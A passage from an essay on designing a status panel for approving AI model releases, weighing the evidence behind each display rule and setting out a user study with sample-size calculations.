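The NRC cites a source for each guideline, but the source is often an earlier set of guidelines rather than an experiment. For example, the guideline that a display should show the actual state of equipment comes from the NRC's 1981 guidelines, published two years after Three Mile Island. For its newer guidance on failing displays, the NRC drew on existing standards, experiments, operating experience and failures of digital systems. The FAA attributes its recommendations to long experience certifying aircraft.

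The rules for the invoice panel have a similarly mixed basis.

| Rule | Main basis | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fill a gap with zero. | Experiments with charts | A single cell has no neighbouring values for comparison. |
| Label passed items as well as failed ones. | Experiment with news headlines | The sharing decisions were hypothetical. |
| Say when an AI checker has abstained, and hide its guess at first. | Experiment with wildlife photographs | Hiding the guess helps less if the guess is often right. |
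| Separate "above the scale" from "sensor fault". | Three Mile Island | The station manager already believed the core was hot. |
| Show the actual state, not the command. | Three Mile Island | It requires a sensor that measures the actual state. |
| Show the age of a reading. | The Dakar controller's screen during Air France 447 | The aircraft had already crashed. |
| Make the summary green only if every required field passes. | Judgement | The light may be amber most of the time. |
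| Use colour for the effect and shape for the reason. | Judgement | Users may read amber as a moderate risk. |
| Make overrides expire. | Judgement | People may renew them without thinking. |

The accidents show that a misleading display can do harm, or at least delay the right response, but not how often a different display would have helped. The rules based on judgement need testing most, including the two that determine how the whole panel looks.

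### Testing what people understand and decide

A test can begin with the labels. The researcher shows a participant each of the six entries by itself and asks what it means and what they would do next. Both questions are necessary because someone may define "undecided" correctly and still approve the release. Participants should answer in their own words, since a multiple-choice list would suggest distinctions they might not have made. Before the test, the researcher should write down the acceptable answers and decide which errors matter most. For example, mistaking "Not tested" for a pass is much worse than mistaking it for a failure.

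People who know that a test is about missing values will look for them, so the next stage should resemble ordinary work. Each participant could make 20 release decisions, 17 with complete information and three with an unknown value, which would first appear in the twelfth decision. The complete cases should include both safe and unsafe models, because otherwise a participant could get a perfect score by holding every model.

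Testers should analyze responses to the first unknown value separately, because people may overlook it and notice the next one, as many students did in the spacecraft experiment. An average over all three unknown values could hide this.

Comparing the proposed panel with the naive one would prove little, because a green "0.0%" gives users nothing to notice. A fairer comparison is a panel that shows a dash for every unknown value. The researcher should assign people to the two panels at random and record three results:

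- how many release a model despite an unknown value that should hold it;
- how many hold a safe model with complete information;
- how many choose a next step that would resolve the gap.

Participants can say at the end which panel they liked, but their preference should not determine which panel is chosen, because people can dislike a design that helps them, as they did with cognitive forcing.

The number of participants depends on the difference the company wants to detect. Suppose a share *p*₁ of people with the dash panel wrongly release the model at the first unknown value, and a share *p*₂ with the proposed panel do so. The number needed in each group is approximately

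*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting one if there is none. If the error rate falls from 40% to 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 = 78.5, so each group needs 79 people.

| Wrong releases with dashes | Wrong releases with the proposed panel | People needed in each group |
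|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 29 |
| 40% | 20% | 79 |
| 40% | 30% | 354 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,316 |

Using several decisions from each person reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who overlooks one gap is likely to overlook another. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, three decisions provide as much information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.3), or about 1.9, independent ones, so the test would need 43 people instead of 79. Repeated decisions don't help measure how people respond to their first unknown value, because each person can meet it only once.

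Few companies have 158 people who approve AI models. Students and online workers are poor substitutes because they don't know the job and would not be held responsible for a bad release. A test with 12 operators can still find bad labels, but it gives only weak evidence that a label is safe. If a label misleads one user in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 12 will misread it. If all 12 read it correctly, the true rate of misreading could still be as high as 22%, by the same calculation as for failure-free trials.

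An hour-long test also can't show how people will treat the panel after six months. The company should keep a log of how often each label appears, how long it stays and how often someone overrides it. If "Not tested" has been on the screen since March and every release has gone ahead under an override, users probably understand the label but no longer act on it. The company should then find out whether the missing test is too expensive or the field should never have been required.
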